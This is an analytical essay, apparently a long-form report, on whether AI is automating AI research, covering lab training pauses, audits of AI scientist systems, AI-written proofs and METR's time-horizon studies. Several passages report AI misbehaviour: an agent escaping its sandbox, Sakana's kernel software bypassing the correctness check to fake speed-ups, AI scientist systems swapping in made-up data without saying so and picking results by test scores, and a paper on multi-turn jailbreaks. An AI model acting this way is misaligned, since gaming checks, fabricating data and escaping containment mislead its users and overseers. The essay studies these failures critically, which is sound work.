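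OpenAI then went ahead with Astra, which Brockman discussed in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. On 20 September OpenAI paused again, this time stopping the training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. Constantin reports that an agent had escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and that OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

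If the length of task that agents can do doubles every three and a half months, the two training pauses together lasted about a quarter of one doubling period. Other work continued during both. The pauses were long by the standards of a company in a close race, but short compared with the years that the AI Futures Project had in mind.

Antitrust law could make an agreement difficult even for companies that want one. On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged, the Associated Press reported, that the leaders' public support for slowing development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Under American antitrust law the plaintiffs have to show an actual agreement, and similar opinions from several executives would not normally be enough. Still, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage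 such statements. Amodei had acknowledged in his essay that some useful coordination would be "legally challenging" and would require government support. Pachocki suggested that each laboratory adopt the common limits individually, which may reflect the same worry.

### Which use of the evidence has had more effect

A score for automated research was not the stated reason for any of these decisions. Training was stopped because of incidents and a cyber rating, and a policy was loosened because of rivals' conduct. Evidence that AI is doing AI research has most visibly affected proposals and outside access. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei noted that a White House accord on superintelligence recommends similar steps across the industry. These are modest gains for restraint, though Amodei also cited the Hugging Face incident in arguing for them.

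The argument for speed has probably had more effect on what companies build. Anthropic gave up a binding promise because of competition, while arguments for restraint have so far led to temporary pauses and voluntary commitments. OpenAI still intends to build an automated researcher, which it presents as a precaution as well as progress, describing it as a way to work on alignment and keep people involved in the self-improvement loop. Two of Anthropic's three unreleased models date from September and November, the months when its chief executive published his essays calling for a slower pace.

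Public documents probably undercount decisions to speed up. A company that pauses has good reasons to announce it, since it may get credit for caution and has to explain the delay, but a company that brings a training run forward because a rival scored well has no reason to tell anyone. The reasons companies give are also selective, because citing an incident the press has already covered is easier than citing an internal research result that might help a competitor.

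Internal messages from the days before each decision would be better evidence, especially if they showed which scores executives had seen and what they had planned to do before seeing them. Embedded evaluators might see some of these messages, but their agreements may not let them publish what they see. The slowdown lawsuit could make more of them public if it survives long enough for the court to order the companies to hand over documents. The plaintiffs would then look for messages about rivals and the pace of development.

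## Independent audits of AI scientist systems

Executives and policymakers mostly base their arguments about automated research on what developers say. Several start-ups have made bolder claims than the large developers, announcing software that carries out a research project by itself, from idea to finished paper. Outsiders have checked some of these AI scientist systems by running the software or re-analysing its results.

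"AI scientist" has no agreed definition. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, requires a system to form hypotheses, test them by experiment and revise its beliefs, so a language model that writes a paper may not qualify. King led the work on Adam, a robot that investigated yeast genes in the 2000s, and calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge in this way. His strict definition helps his claim that Adam was first, and start-ups have been just as keen to claim firsts.

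### The AI Scientist, at $15 a paper

In an August 2024 post, Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up, introduced The AI Scientist as "the first comprehensive system for fully automatic scientific discovery". It said the software could turn an idea into a full machine-learning paper for about $15, and could write papers that would earn a "Weak Accept" at a top conference, as judged by an automated reviewer Sakana had also built. Further down the post, Sakana admitted that the software sometimes implemented its ideas wrongly, compared them unfairly with existing methods and had trouble telling which of two numbers was larger.

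Six months later, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) published *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, which they believed was the first thorough outside test of the system. Sakana's paper had more than 100 citations by then, and the auditors noticed that the most enthusiastic reviewers had never run the software.

The auditors asked the software to study recommendation algorithms that use less energy. They had assumed that a prompt would be enough, but they also had to write a working experiment in a special format, a plotting script and two starting ideas. The software, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, added ten ideas of its own and classified all twelve as new. Several were well known, including micro-batching, which splits training data into small portions. The software searched for earlier work by keyword but failed to cite papers that used the exact name of one of the auditors'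 starting ideas.

Five of the twelve experiments never ran because of coding errors that the software could not fix. The other seven each led to a paper. These papers cited a median of five works, mostly old ones, and four of the seven contained wrong or invented numbers.

Some experiments ran without errors but were still worthless. One aimed to save energy in cross-validation, in which researchers test a model on several slices of their data in turn, by using fewer slices. The plan was to try two, three, four and five, but the software used two every time. It never re-ran the standard method for comparison, yet reported that the new method gave better results. The auditors said this was impossible because the method can only save energy. In another experiment, the software claimed success for an energy-saving algorithm that cut training time from 116 seconds to 115 and used more memory.

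The audit supported Sakana's price, but only if labor is excluded. The auditors paid OpenAI $42 for the whole experiment, or $6 a paper. They also spent 25 hours preparing the experiment and reviewing results, not counting installation, or about three and a half hours a paper. At $20 an hour, that labor would cost $70 a paper, more than ten times the bill for the model. Sachs (2026), in *AI researchers are coming*, later misreported the three and a half hours of human work as the time the AI needed.

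Beel and colleagues compared the papers to the work of "an unmotivated undergraduate student rushing to meet a deadline", but still called the system a significant leap forward because almost nothing like it had existed a few years before. They thought its faults were technical hurdles that later systems would probably overcome. They acknowledged that they had used only one dataset, field and template. A more experienced user might have got more experiments to run. The set-up is less likely to explain the invented numbers or a missing comparison, and a system marketed as fully automatic should not depend so much on its user.

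### The hundredfold speed-up that wasn't

In February 2025 Sakana announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which writes kernels to make AI run faster on Nvidia's chips. The company said in a press release, quoted in ARPU's *Sakana AI Claims 100x Boost in AI Training Efficiency*, that the way to get much stronger AI was "to automate the development of AI using AI". *Import AI 401* (Clark, 2025) reported advertised speed-ups "as high as 10—100x" over PyTorch, the standard library for building neural networks.

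Sakana's own technical paper reported much more modest results than the headline claim, even before anyone found a mistake in the paper. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) tested the software on KernelBench, a public set of 250 tasks. The software matched or beat ordinary PyTorch on 186 of them, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times. The median across all 250 tasks was 1.34 times, and the headline claim came from a few extreme cases.

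When people tried the kernels, one user measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model*, and Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, pointed to a subtle bug in the code. The AI had bypassed the check for correct answers. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a common trick of this type, in which a kernel computes nothing and so runs extremely fast. It can still pass because the checker reads the output from a region of memory that may hold the right answer from an earlier calculation.

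*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that before the launch, Sakana had caught its software reusing earlier results and had thrown those runs out. This should have prompted the company to look for other exploits. Within four days of the date on its paper, Sakana confirmed the exploit, apologised for its "oversight" and promised a revision. Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated" to speed* reports that Ha told Nikkei Asia the real gain would be "closer to the 10% to 100% level".

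The revision, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), came out in September. The team ran an updated system on 200 of the tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times. When they removed the tasks that could be gamed, it fell to 1.49 times, well inside Ha's range. They showed kernels with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times and built a stricter benchmark. They also cited METR, which had identified about 40 faulty tasks in KernelBench, so a safety evaluator's work helped to correct a start-up's advertising.

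Sakana handled the correction well, and outsiders could find the error within days only because the company had released its kernels. A firm that had published only the headline number would probably have gone uncorrected for longer. The recent Sakana episode partly explains why sceptics were so wary when Intology announced hundredfold kernel speed-ups for Locus that November.

### One workshop paper out of three

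In March 2025 Sakana AI reported in *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* that a new version of The AI Scientist had written a paper that passed peer review. The company said that, to its knowledge, this was the first fully AI-generated paper to pass the same process as human scientists' work. A year later Nature published a full account by Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*.

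With the organisers' consent, Sakana and its university partners submitted three AI-generated papers to a workshop at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI, but not which ones. One of the three papers got scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. The other two scored too low to be accepted.

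The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and the main conference 32%. If each paper has a chance p of acceptance, the chance that at least one of n gets in is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each paper had a 70% chance of acceptance, three average submissions would produce at least one acceptance 97% of the time, and two acceptances would be typical. One out of three is therefore a slightly poor result for this workshop, though three papers are too few to show that the AI's were worse than average. The workshop also specialised in methods that had failed, which suited a system whose ideas often did not work, and the accepted paper reported a negative result. Jakob Macke, a machine-learning professor quoted by Sachs, said that not all scientists regard such a paper as properly peer-reviewed.

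Lu and colleagues also chose what the reviewers saw, manually selecting the most promising outputs at each stage. They checked whether the idea suited the workshop, whether the code ran and implemented the idea correctly, and whether the formatting was right. They did not edit the papers, and they argue that without this selection the system would still have produced the same papers, along with others, at a higher total cost.

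This is a fair defence of the claim that an AI wrote the paper, but a weak defence of the claim that an AI did the research alone. Deciding which experiments to believe is part of research, and human researchers do it themselves when they discard drafts. Here, people also checked whether the code does what the paper claims, which the first version could not do when Beel and colleagues tested it.

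Two partners in the project gave the public different accounts of how much people were involved. UBC Science's press release *New AI scientist conducts its own research* (2026) said the system could carry out an experiment from beginning to end "without the assistance of humans". Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) said that people had selected the most promising work at each stage.

In their Nature paper, Lu and colleagues concede that the system cannot meet the standards of top conferences, or even consistently meet those of workshops. The team's own reviewers thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. The faults the paper lists overlap heavily with those that Beel and colleagues found in the first version, including wrong implementations, repeated figures and invented details. *The AI Scientist-v2*, an abstract for the workshop, adds that checking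 the output takes a lot of time.

After listing these faults, Lu and colleagues argue that many may soon disappear, citing METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI can "reliably" complete. Here too "reliably" means half the time, so the trend is a poor basis for predicting that software will stop making mistakes in its experiments. The citation also shows how a chart meant to track a danger can become evidence for a product's prospects in a leading scientific journal.

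### Zochi, which outsiders could not run

Other companies besides Sakana claimed a first that month. R&D World (2025) added a note to its story about Sakana's paper after learning that Autoscience had already announced workshop acceptances for its agent Carl. Intology, which later launched Locus, introduced its artificial scientist, Zochi, on 14 March and reported three workshop acceptances.

In May 2025 Intology made a stronger claim. Soren Dunn, a founding engineer there, describes a Zochi paper accepted by ACL, a leading conference on language technology, as "the first fully autonomous publication in a top scientific venue". The paper presents a method for getting chatbots to break their safety rules over several turns of conversation. According to Dunn, its reviews put it in the top 8.2% of submissions.

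This venue was much more demanding than a workshop, so the acceptance is better evidence of quality than Sakana's, but it is weaker evidence of autonomy. Intology said that people did some work on the papers, such as preparing figures and fixing the formatting, so "fully autonomous" is the wrong description, even though those jobs are minor. More importantly, people at the company decided what to submit, and the number of accepted papers doesn't show how many projects they discarded.

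Nobody outside Intology can easily check its claim about Zochi. *The more you automate, the less you see*, a study of the pitfalls of AI scientist systems, lists Zochi as closed and leaves blank which stages of research it automates, while marking all four for Sakana's first AI Scientist. Dunn also reports that Zochi's early papers scored an average of 7.67 out of 10 under another conference's guidelines, but doesn't say who scored them. Sakana's openness led to an unflattering audit within six months, while Intology's claim remains largely untested, so a reader who only counted failed audits would wrongly trust Intology more.

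### Kosmos and the radiation data

Edison Scientific launched Kosmos, an AI scientist for the natural sciences, in November 2025. The company said early users estimated that a one-day run did about six months of their own work. This estimate is a self-report with the same weakness as the Anthropic staff poll, and it also assumes the results are worth having.

In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) tested three hypotheses that Kosmos had generated from public data on radiation and cancer. They rebuilt each analysis and checked whether randomly chosen genes would have done as well. The genes named in a hypothesis should do clearly better than random ones.

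| Kosmos's hypothesis | Random genes that did at least as well | Auditors' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Five DNA-repair genes predict how strongly cells respond to radiation | 75.6% | False |
| OGT predicts how strongly radiation suppresses a group of genes | 34.1% | Not supported |
| CDO1 predicts how strongly radiation activates another group | 0.39% | Well supported |
| Twelve genes predict the return of prostate cancer | 1.66% on one measure, 37.4% on another | Uncertain |

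The table has four rows because the second hypothesis named two genes, OGT and CDO1. Nusrat and Nusrat count one success, one failure and one uncertain result, but the record is a little worse when counted by gene.

The data support neither the harshest nor the kindest of these verdicts. The DNA-repair hypothesis rested on four cell lines. Four items can be ranked in 24 ways, so even a perfect match or a perfect reversal would turn up by chance one time in twelve, and no result could have met the usual one-in-twenty threshold for significance. "Untestable with this data" would be more accurate than "false", but Kosmos still should not have presented the link as an interesting discovery.

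Nusrat and Nusrat compared CDO1 with 10,000 random genes and found that 39 of them (0.39%) correlated at least as strongly. If Kosmos found CDO1 by searching the same data for strong correlations, it was bound to find something similar. They think Kosmos also drew on the scientific literature, which would make a lucky find less likely. But they acknowledge that they tested the hypotheses on data Kosmos had already analysed, and only new data would show whether the CDO1 result was due to chance.

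Three hypotheses in one field are too few to give a general error rate for Kosmos, but they show why "six months in a day" is a poor measure of its work. Kosmos wrote up the weak hypotheses as fluently as the strong one, so a specialist has to spend time checking all of them. People had also done some of the work before the run began. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that human researchers specified the problem, provided the data and defined success for Kosmos, as they did for similar systems.

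### How a weak result becomes a strong claim

Hidden selection is probably the most damaging habit, because it can make a very unreliable system look good. Suppose only one in twenty of a system's papers deserves acceptance. By the formula above, a company that generates 50 papers has a 92% chance of getting at least one that does. If its staff can recognise that paper and submit only that one, they can truthfully announce that an AI wrote an accepted paper, without mentioning that it wrote 50. Sakana disclosed that it filtered, which is more than most do, but the main text of the Nature paper does not give the number of discarded candidates.

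Weak baselines are harder to spot because the measured gain may be real. One of the AI CUDA Engineer's best results was a speed-up of about 57 times when multiplying by a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except along its diagonal. This multiplication only requires scaling each row of the other matrix, so for n-by-n matrices it takes n² multiplications, while the general method takes n³. If the baseline uses the general method, a programmer who notices the zeros can get a huge speed-up without writing an especially good kernel. Lange and colleagues later listed inefficient baselines among KernelBench's flaws.

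Similarly, a company whose paper gets into a workshop that accepts 70% of submissions can truthfully say the paper "passed peer review," though the phrase suggests the standard of a good journal.

Sakana's automated reviewer shows how a grader can favour its maker even when it seems well tested. Sakana AI announced in 2026 that the reviewer "matches human performance", based on a measure called balanced accuracy:

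balanced accuracy = 1 − (wrongly accepted + wrongly rejected) / 2

The Nature paper reports both the share of rejected papers that the reviewer would have accepted ("wrongly accepted") and the share of accepted papers that it would have rejected ("wrongly rejected").

| Reviewer | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in a 2021 conference experiment | 17% | 52% | 66% |
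| Sakana's software, on papers from 2025 | 52% | 17% | 66% |

The totals match because the human reviewers and the software make opposite errors at similar rates. People turned down half of the papers that another committee accepted, while the software would have accepted half of the papers that the conference rejected. The two rows come from different conferences, so the comparison is rough. But a company that wants to know whether its AI's doubtful papers are good enough should not use a grader that accepts half of the bad ones. The 2024 version, which Sakana had also advertised as near-human, apparently had the opposite fault. When Beel and colleagues gave it ten human papers, half of which a conference had accepted, it rejected nine and accepted one that people had turned down.

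Sakana also used the newer reviewer to claim "a clear scaling law", in which better underlying models produce better papers. This is more believable than the claim of human performance, because a lenient grader can still rank models correctly. But newer models may have learned to write in a way that other language models score highly. A small panel of human reviewers could test this fairly cheaply by scoring papers from old and new models without knowing which was which.

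### What the proofs of autumn 2026 change

Some inflated claims about AI scientists soon came true, and sceptics have to account for that. Sakana's 2024 announcement left open whether an AI could ever propose "genuinely paradigm-shifting ideas", and the audit found that Sakana's system presented textbook methods as new. Two years after the announcement, AI systems were solving problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

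On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which limits how well fast algorithms can approximate the best answer to many optimisation problems. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that dated from the 1970s. All three proofs have versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson covered them on his blog. In his October post, *The Mathocalypse*, he reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, thought its proof used a completely new construction.

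These proofs show that language models can do more than recombine what they have read. They are also largely unaffected by the practices that inflated the earlier claims. A theorem is just as true if a company made 10,000 attempts and published only the one that worked. The result doesn't depend on a weak baseline or a lenient referee, and Lean, which checks the proofs, isn't the developer's own product. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original conjecture, but that is much less work than checking the proof.

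AI research mostly lacks such a checker. Testing a new training method means training models with it, which can take days or weeks, and the results vary from run to run. Selecting only the best results is therefore misleading. Someone who tests 20 useless methods, each with a 5% chance of looking good by luck, has a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent success. A method that works on small models may also fail on large ones, as happened when Anthropic tried the method behind its agents' 97% result on production-scale models.

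When machine learning has a quick automatic test, the test is often easier to fool than Lean. The AI CUDA Engineer got past the check for kernel writing, which looked like an ideal case because a computer can measure speed and compare outputs. Better tests can fix much of this. The parts of AI research with fast and trustworthy scoring will probably be automated first, and METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic on well-specified tasks fits that pattern.

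People had also chosen the mathematical problems long before. Everyone in the field knew that the Unique Games Conjecture mattered and what would count as settling it. Much of the skill in AI research lies in finding a question that is worth the computing time, and a proof of a famous conjecture gives no evidence about that skill. "AI-written" also doesn't always mean that the AI worked alone. Radar Digital reported that when Google DeepMind proved a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in December, the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided its team of agents.

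Bisht and colleagues make a similar distinction. They are sceptical about autonomous discovery in fields of natural science where an experiment takes months and scientists have to interpret the result, but they do not dispute claims of autonomy in mathematics, where a proof assistant reports errors within seconds. AI research falls between the two, since its experiments run entirely on computers but are slow, noisy and expensive.

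The proofs do make the older audits less informative about current systems. Beel and colleagues tested software built on a model from May 2024, and an AI scientist system depends heavily on its underlying model. Bisht and colleagues cite research in which the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance in agents' success and the scaffold for 1.5%. Locus's ten-point gain over Opus 5 shows that a scaffold can matter much more, but a system built on a late-2026 model should still do far better than the one Beel and colleagues tested.

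How much better is unclear, because nobody has repeated the audit. Nature's *AI isn't ready to research itself* (2026) reported the closest equivalent in August, a test in which an agentic system developed the ideas of two computer-science papers. The system succeeded, but the papers' original authors were not impressed. The test came two months before the first of the big proofs, and two papers are a tiny sample. Its design is still better than a workshop submission for judging research ability, because the graders had already spent months on the same question and had no product to sell.

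## Experiments and field tests of what high scores leave out

Outside auditors of a finished product can often show that a result is wrong, but they usually have to guess how the software arrived at it. Researchers can explain failures better in controlled experiments, because they design the task and know in advance what an honest result would look like.

### Testing AI scientist systems for bad habits

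In *The more you automate, the less you see*, Ziming Luo, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Nihar Shah tested two AI scientist systems with public code, Agent Laboratory and the second version of Sakana's The AI Scientist. They invented a puzzle that could not have been in either system's training data. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol", decides whether the row is valid. The systems had to develop a program that learns the rule from examples, test it and write a paper.

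A researcher can make a weak method look good by testing it on easy data. To see whether Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist would do this, Luo and colleagues offered each system 20 datasets with meaningless names, listed the best previous score on each, and asked it to choose four. The AI Scientist made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when it could not see the previous scores. Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets on the list in 82% of the runs in which it chose any, although the order was random each time. Random selection would produce those four about once in 4,845 runs.

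The next test was for data leakage, in which a program trains on the data meant to test it, which inflates its score. The researchers gave 20% or 30% of the test items the wrong label, so a program that hasn't trained on the test data can score only about 80% or 70%. Neither system trained on the test data in any of its 20 runs. But in two of Agent Laboratory's runs and five of The AI Scientist's, the software replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had made up. Three of those runs scored 100%. Some of the resulting papers did not mention the substitution, so their readers would have trusted the scores.

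Luo and colleagues also gave both systems two equally good scoring methods and corrupted the labels so that one method gave a lower score. They found no sign that either system deliberately reported only the higher score, as a dishonest researcher would. Agent Laboratory reported only the first-listed score in all 20 runs where the instructions put the shape-based method first, including ten where that score was the lower one. The AI Scientist reported neither score in 16 of its 40 runs and used measures of its own choosing. These errors seem careless rather than deceptive, but a customer who asked for a particular measurement would still not have got it.

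The most serious fault was selecting results after the fact. Both systems try several experiments and use an internal scoring step to decide which to develop or report. The researchers gave this step sets of five experiments, ranked by their results on training and validation data, which a researcher may use freely during development. They reversed the scores on the test data, so that the worst experiment appeared to have the best test result. A sound scoring step would have made the same choices before and after the reversal.

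| System | Chose the best experiment: true scores | Chose the best: reversed scores | Chose the worst: true scores | Chose the worst: reversed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5% | 43.5% | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist, version 2 | 82% | 31.5% | 0% | 49% |

Choosing which results to report by their test scores partly selects for luck. Suppose a system tries 20 methods, each with a true accuracy of 70%, on a test of 1,000 items. The best of them will score about 72.7% on average, so the system can report an improvement of almost three points when there has been none.

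In practice, the experiment with the worst validation result seldom has the best test result, so the reversal exaggerates how often this habit would change the outcome. The models behind both systems are also old now. A better model would not necessarily fix the fault, though, because the software passes test scores to the scoring step, which should not have them. Developers could fix this by withholding the test scores until the end.

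Readers are unlikely to notice any of the four faults from the paper alone. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for them in a balanced set of projects, some with faults planted by hand. The model was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% when also given the code and the logs of every experiment. Even then, it raised a false alarm on 30% of the clean projects. If one project in ten had a given fault, fewer than a quarter of the model's alarms would be correct. Luo and colleagues reasonably want journals to require the logs, but someone would still have to check what the auditing software flags.

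### Right answers with wrong explanations

An AI agent can also get a correct result and misunderstand why it is correct. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a physics problem to which he knew a good answer. A simulated detector buried in ice records flashes of light from two kinds of particle, muons and electrons. The agent has to find a feature of the light's arrival times that distinguishes them. One such feature is the share of light that arrives within a nanosecond of the first photon, which at 10 metres is about 37% for muons and 17% for electrons.

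Five agents worked on the problem without hints, and none found a timing measure that worked across the distances tested. Three came close, but they measured the share of light arriving in the first fifth or quarter of each flash, however long the flash lasted. At 10 metres this gave 92% for electrons and 69% for muons, so the agents concluded that electrons produce the sharper initial burst. When Eulig measured the same data over a fixed nanosecond, muons had the sharper burst. The difference the agents relied on had disappeared by 25 metres, where both particles were at 51%, but all three agents would have passed a test run only at 10 metres.

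He found this pattern in 4 of 20 runs with Opus 4.6 and in 3 of 8 with two other models. Five agents that received the correct formula all used it properly, so the model could carry out the analysis but did not discover it. Another five received a false hint about the particles, and all rejected it because of the data. One of these then defended a different measure with claims that its own tables contradicted. Agents can evidently check someone else's idea much more carefully than their own.

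These are small numbers from one simulation, and one physicist judged which explanations were wrong. Still, his remedy is cheap and sensible. He proposes testing the claim under conditions the agent did not try and recomputing the key quantity where the right one is known. The two checks caught all seven cases, though these were the same runs he had used to define the problem. In AI research, the equivalent would be trying a new training method on a much larger model before announcing that it works. This costs far more than moving a simulated detector, so a company in a hurry has a reason to skip it.

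### Being faster and feeling faster

People and agents do most AI research together in 2026, and a benchmark that an agent takes alone does not measure how much it speeds up the people working with it. In METR's best-known attempt to measure this uplift, from early 2025, sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source software they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they thought it had made them about 20% faster.

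The slowdown came from tools that nobody would choose today, so it is a mistake to cite it as evidence about current agents. The developers' misjudgement is still informative. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took them 119 minutes with it. If they believed AI had cut the time by 20%, they must have thought the task would have taken about 149 minutes without it. They overestimated the time they would have needed by about half, even though they had maintained the software for years.

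A follow-up with late-2025 tools found that AI probably helped. METR (2026) estimated in February that developers from the original trial needed 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone rules out that AI made no difference. The often-quoted speed-up of about 20% fits only the returning developers, because needing 18% less time makes them about 1.2 times as fast.

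METR believes that the true gain could be much higher, because the developers and tasks most likely to benefit were missing from the experiment. People who rely on AI don't want to do half their work without it, so they may decline to take part or withhold certain tasks. Suppose AI halves the time for 30 of a developer's 100 one-hour tasks and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 15%. If the developer withholds 20 of the 30 tasks that benefit, the experiment will measure a saving of about 6%. The February progress report from METR (2026) also noted that developers had begun to run several agents at once. If a developer starts one agent and works on something else while it runs, it's unclear how many hours the first task took.

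METR's later pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 avoided the first problem by giving everybody an AI model and randomising which one. People are much more willing to accept an older model than none. However, the 1.8-fold speed-up METR measured is the gain from using the newer model instead of the older one, so it cannot be compared directly with estimates of the gain over working without AI.

Companies rarely run experiments like these on their own staff. Many instead ask people to estimate their gain from AI, as Anthropic did in its poll of 130 employees. Respondents then have to imagine doing the same work without AI. The developers in the 2025 trial did this badly, even though they had just done similar tasks with and without it. METR (2026) still ran a survey in the spring, as a cheap and useful addition to other evidence.

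METR's survey asked separately about speed and about the value of what people produced. The two differ greatly when AI changes which tasks people choose to do. An engineer who makes a chart in six minutes instead of an hour is ten times faster at making charts. But if she wouldn't have made it without AI, she has spent six minutes and gained only the value of an optional chart. People may also judge their speed by effort, and waiting for an agent is less tiring than typing. A staff estimate is therefore better evidence that people like a tool than of how many times faster it makes them.

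### How far to trust the time horizon

The time horizon compares an agent's success with how long people took to do the same tasks, so it doesn't rely on people's impressions. Its weaknesses are in the choice of tasks and people, and METR has been fairly open about them. In a list of limitations for METR, one of the original study's main authors wrote that many people overstate the time horizon's precision and draw conclusions that the evidence does not fully support. His example was Claude Opus 4.5, for which METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. He had no idea whether the true value was three and a half hours or six and a half.

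The horizon also varies with the kind of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at its screen than for software tasks. The original tasks mostly resemble exercises that a computer can grade, and developers train their models extensively on such exercises. Most of the tasks are also self-contained, while people on months-long projects have to deal with colleagues, changing plans and vague instructions.

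The study also cannot show when an agent is reliable enough to work unsupervised. METR would need about 300 varied tasks of each length to measure a horizon at 99% success, because a model at that level would fail only about one task in 100. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, a perfect model would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

Nathan Witkin went further in Transformer, arguing that the chart "cannot be saved". His strongest complaint was about the people METR timed, whom it recruited mainly through its staff's professional contacts. METR had only about three successful attempts per task, many by the same individuals. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, so most could earn more by working slowly. On short tasks, they spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. All of this makes the human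 times too long, which makes the AI models look better than they are.

Witkin also found that about a third of the software tasks he could trace had public solutions, which models may have memorised. He noted that no model had succeeded on more than 30% of the messier, more realistic half of the tasks. That figure covers models tested for the March 2025 study, so it no longer describes what agents can do, but the criticism of the method still applies.

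METR did not comment before Witkin's article came out, but it concedes several of his points in its own material. It agrees that its human times are probably too long, because the people it timed knew little about the projects beforehand. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. It also found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program graded it. METR's main defence is that the trend matters more than any single value.

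Some simple mathematics shows how far this defence works. Suppose the true human time for a task depends on METR's measured time like this:

true time = c × (measured time)^a

If a is 1, the measured times are all wrong by the same factor, and the doubling time is unaffected. For instance, if people who knew the work would be five times as fast as METR's contractors, a horizon of ten hours would really be two hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, agents would make up the difference in about eight months. But if the times for long tasks are exaggerated more than the times for short ones, the trend is wrong too. If a is 0.8, a task that seems ten times as long as another is only 6.3 times as long, and the doubling time rises from 3.6 months to 4.5.

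Witkin thinks the human times are probably more exaggerated for long tasks, since expert knowledge saves more time on them. He also argued that METR's error bars ignore uncertainty about the human times, which he said would be enormous. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, added this uncertainty to METR's analysis. The intervals for individual models became only 14% wider, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This is strong evidence against the claim that the trend is just noise. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, so at least one flaw made AI look worse.

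A systematic error in the human times could still move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which could make the doubling time itself wrong. Nobody has tested for this bias, though ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data to do so. Until somebody does, it is reasonable to believe that the horizon is growing exponentially and fast, that its current value could be off by a factor of several, and that differences of 10% or 20% between rival models are meaningless.

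### What METR found in November 2026

METR's next update used harder tasks. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, roughly twice as fast as in the original study. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. They usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on its coding and optimisation tasks, and they were also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

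Judgement was weaker. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is close to METR's daily work, and fully automating AI research would require solving open-ended problems of this kind. METR had reached a similar view in its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 (METR, 2026). It found the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Anthropic could review and edit the summary of these findings before METR approved it.

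Models become harder to measure as they improve. In January, METR increased the number of tasks in its suite that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. A model that solves most of those tasks leaves only a few failures to use in estimating its time horizon. By March, METR (2026) was warning that its results had become more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one error in the statistical model cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%, but had less effect on older ones.

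The obvious solution, adding longer tasks, is expensive. For two people to attempt each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours, METR would need 3,200 hours of specialist work, or more than a year and a half of one person's full-time labour. That would cost up to $320,000 at the hourly rates Witkin reported, before bonuses or failed attempts. Human times also stop being a useful comparison when models outperform everyone METR can recruit. Open-ended work has no answer key, so people have to grade every attempt. Access to a company's private data is of limited help. METR wrote that much of the evidence it saw inside Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

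Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He calculated that the METR-based time horizon at 80% success was 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These METR figures are extrapolated from other benchmark scores, not measured by METR. Familiarity with the code could also explain much of the gap, because METR's maintainers were 5 to 18 times as fast on their own code as outside contractors were. Adjusting for this would leave a gap of roughly two to seven times for OpenAI, which vague goals and untidy work could plausibly explain.

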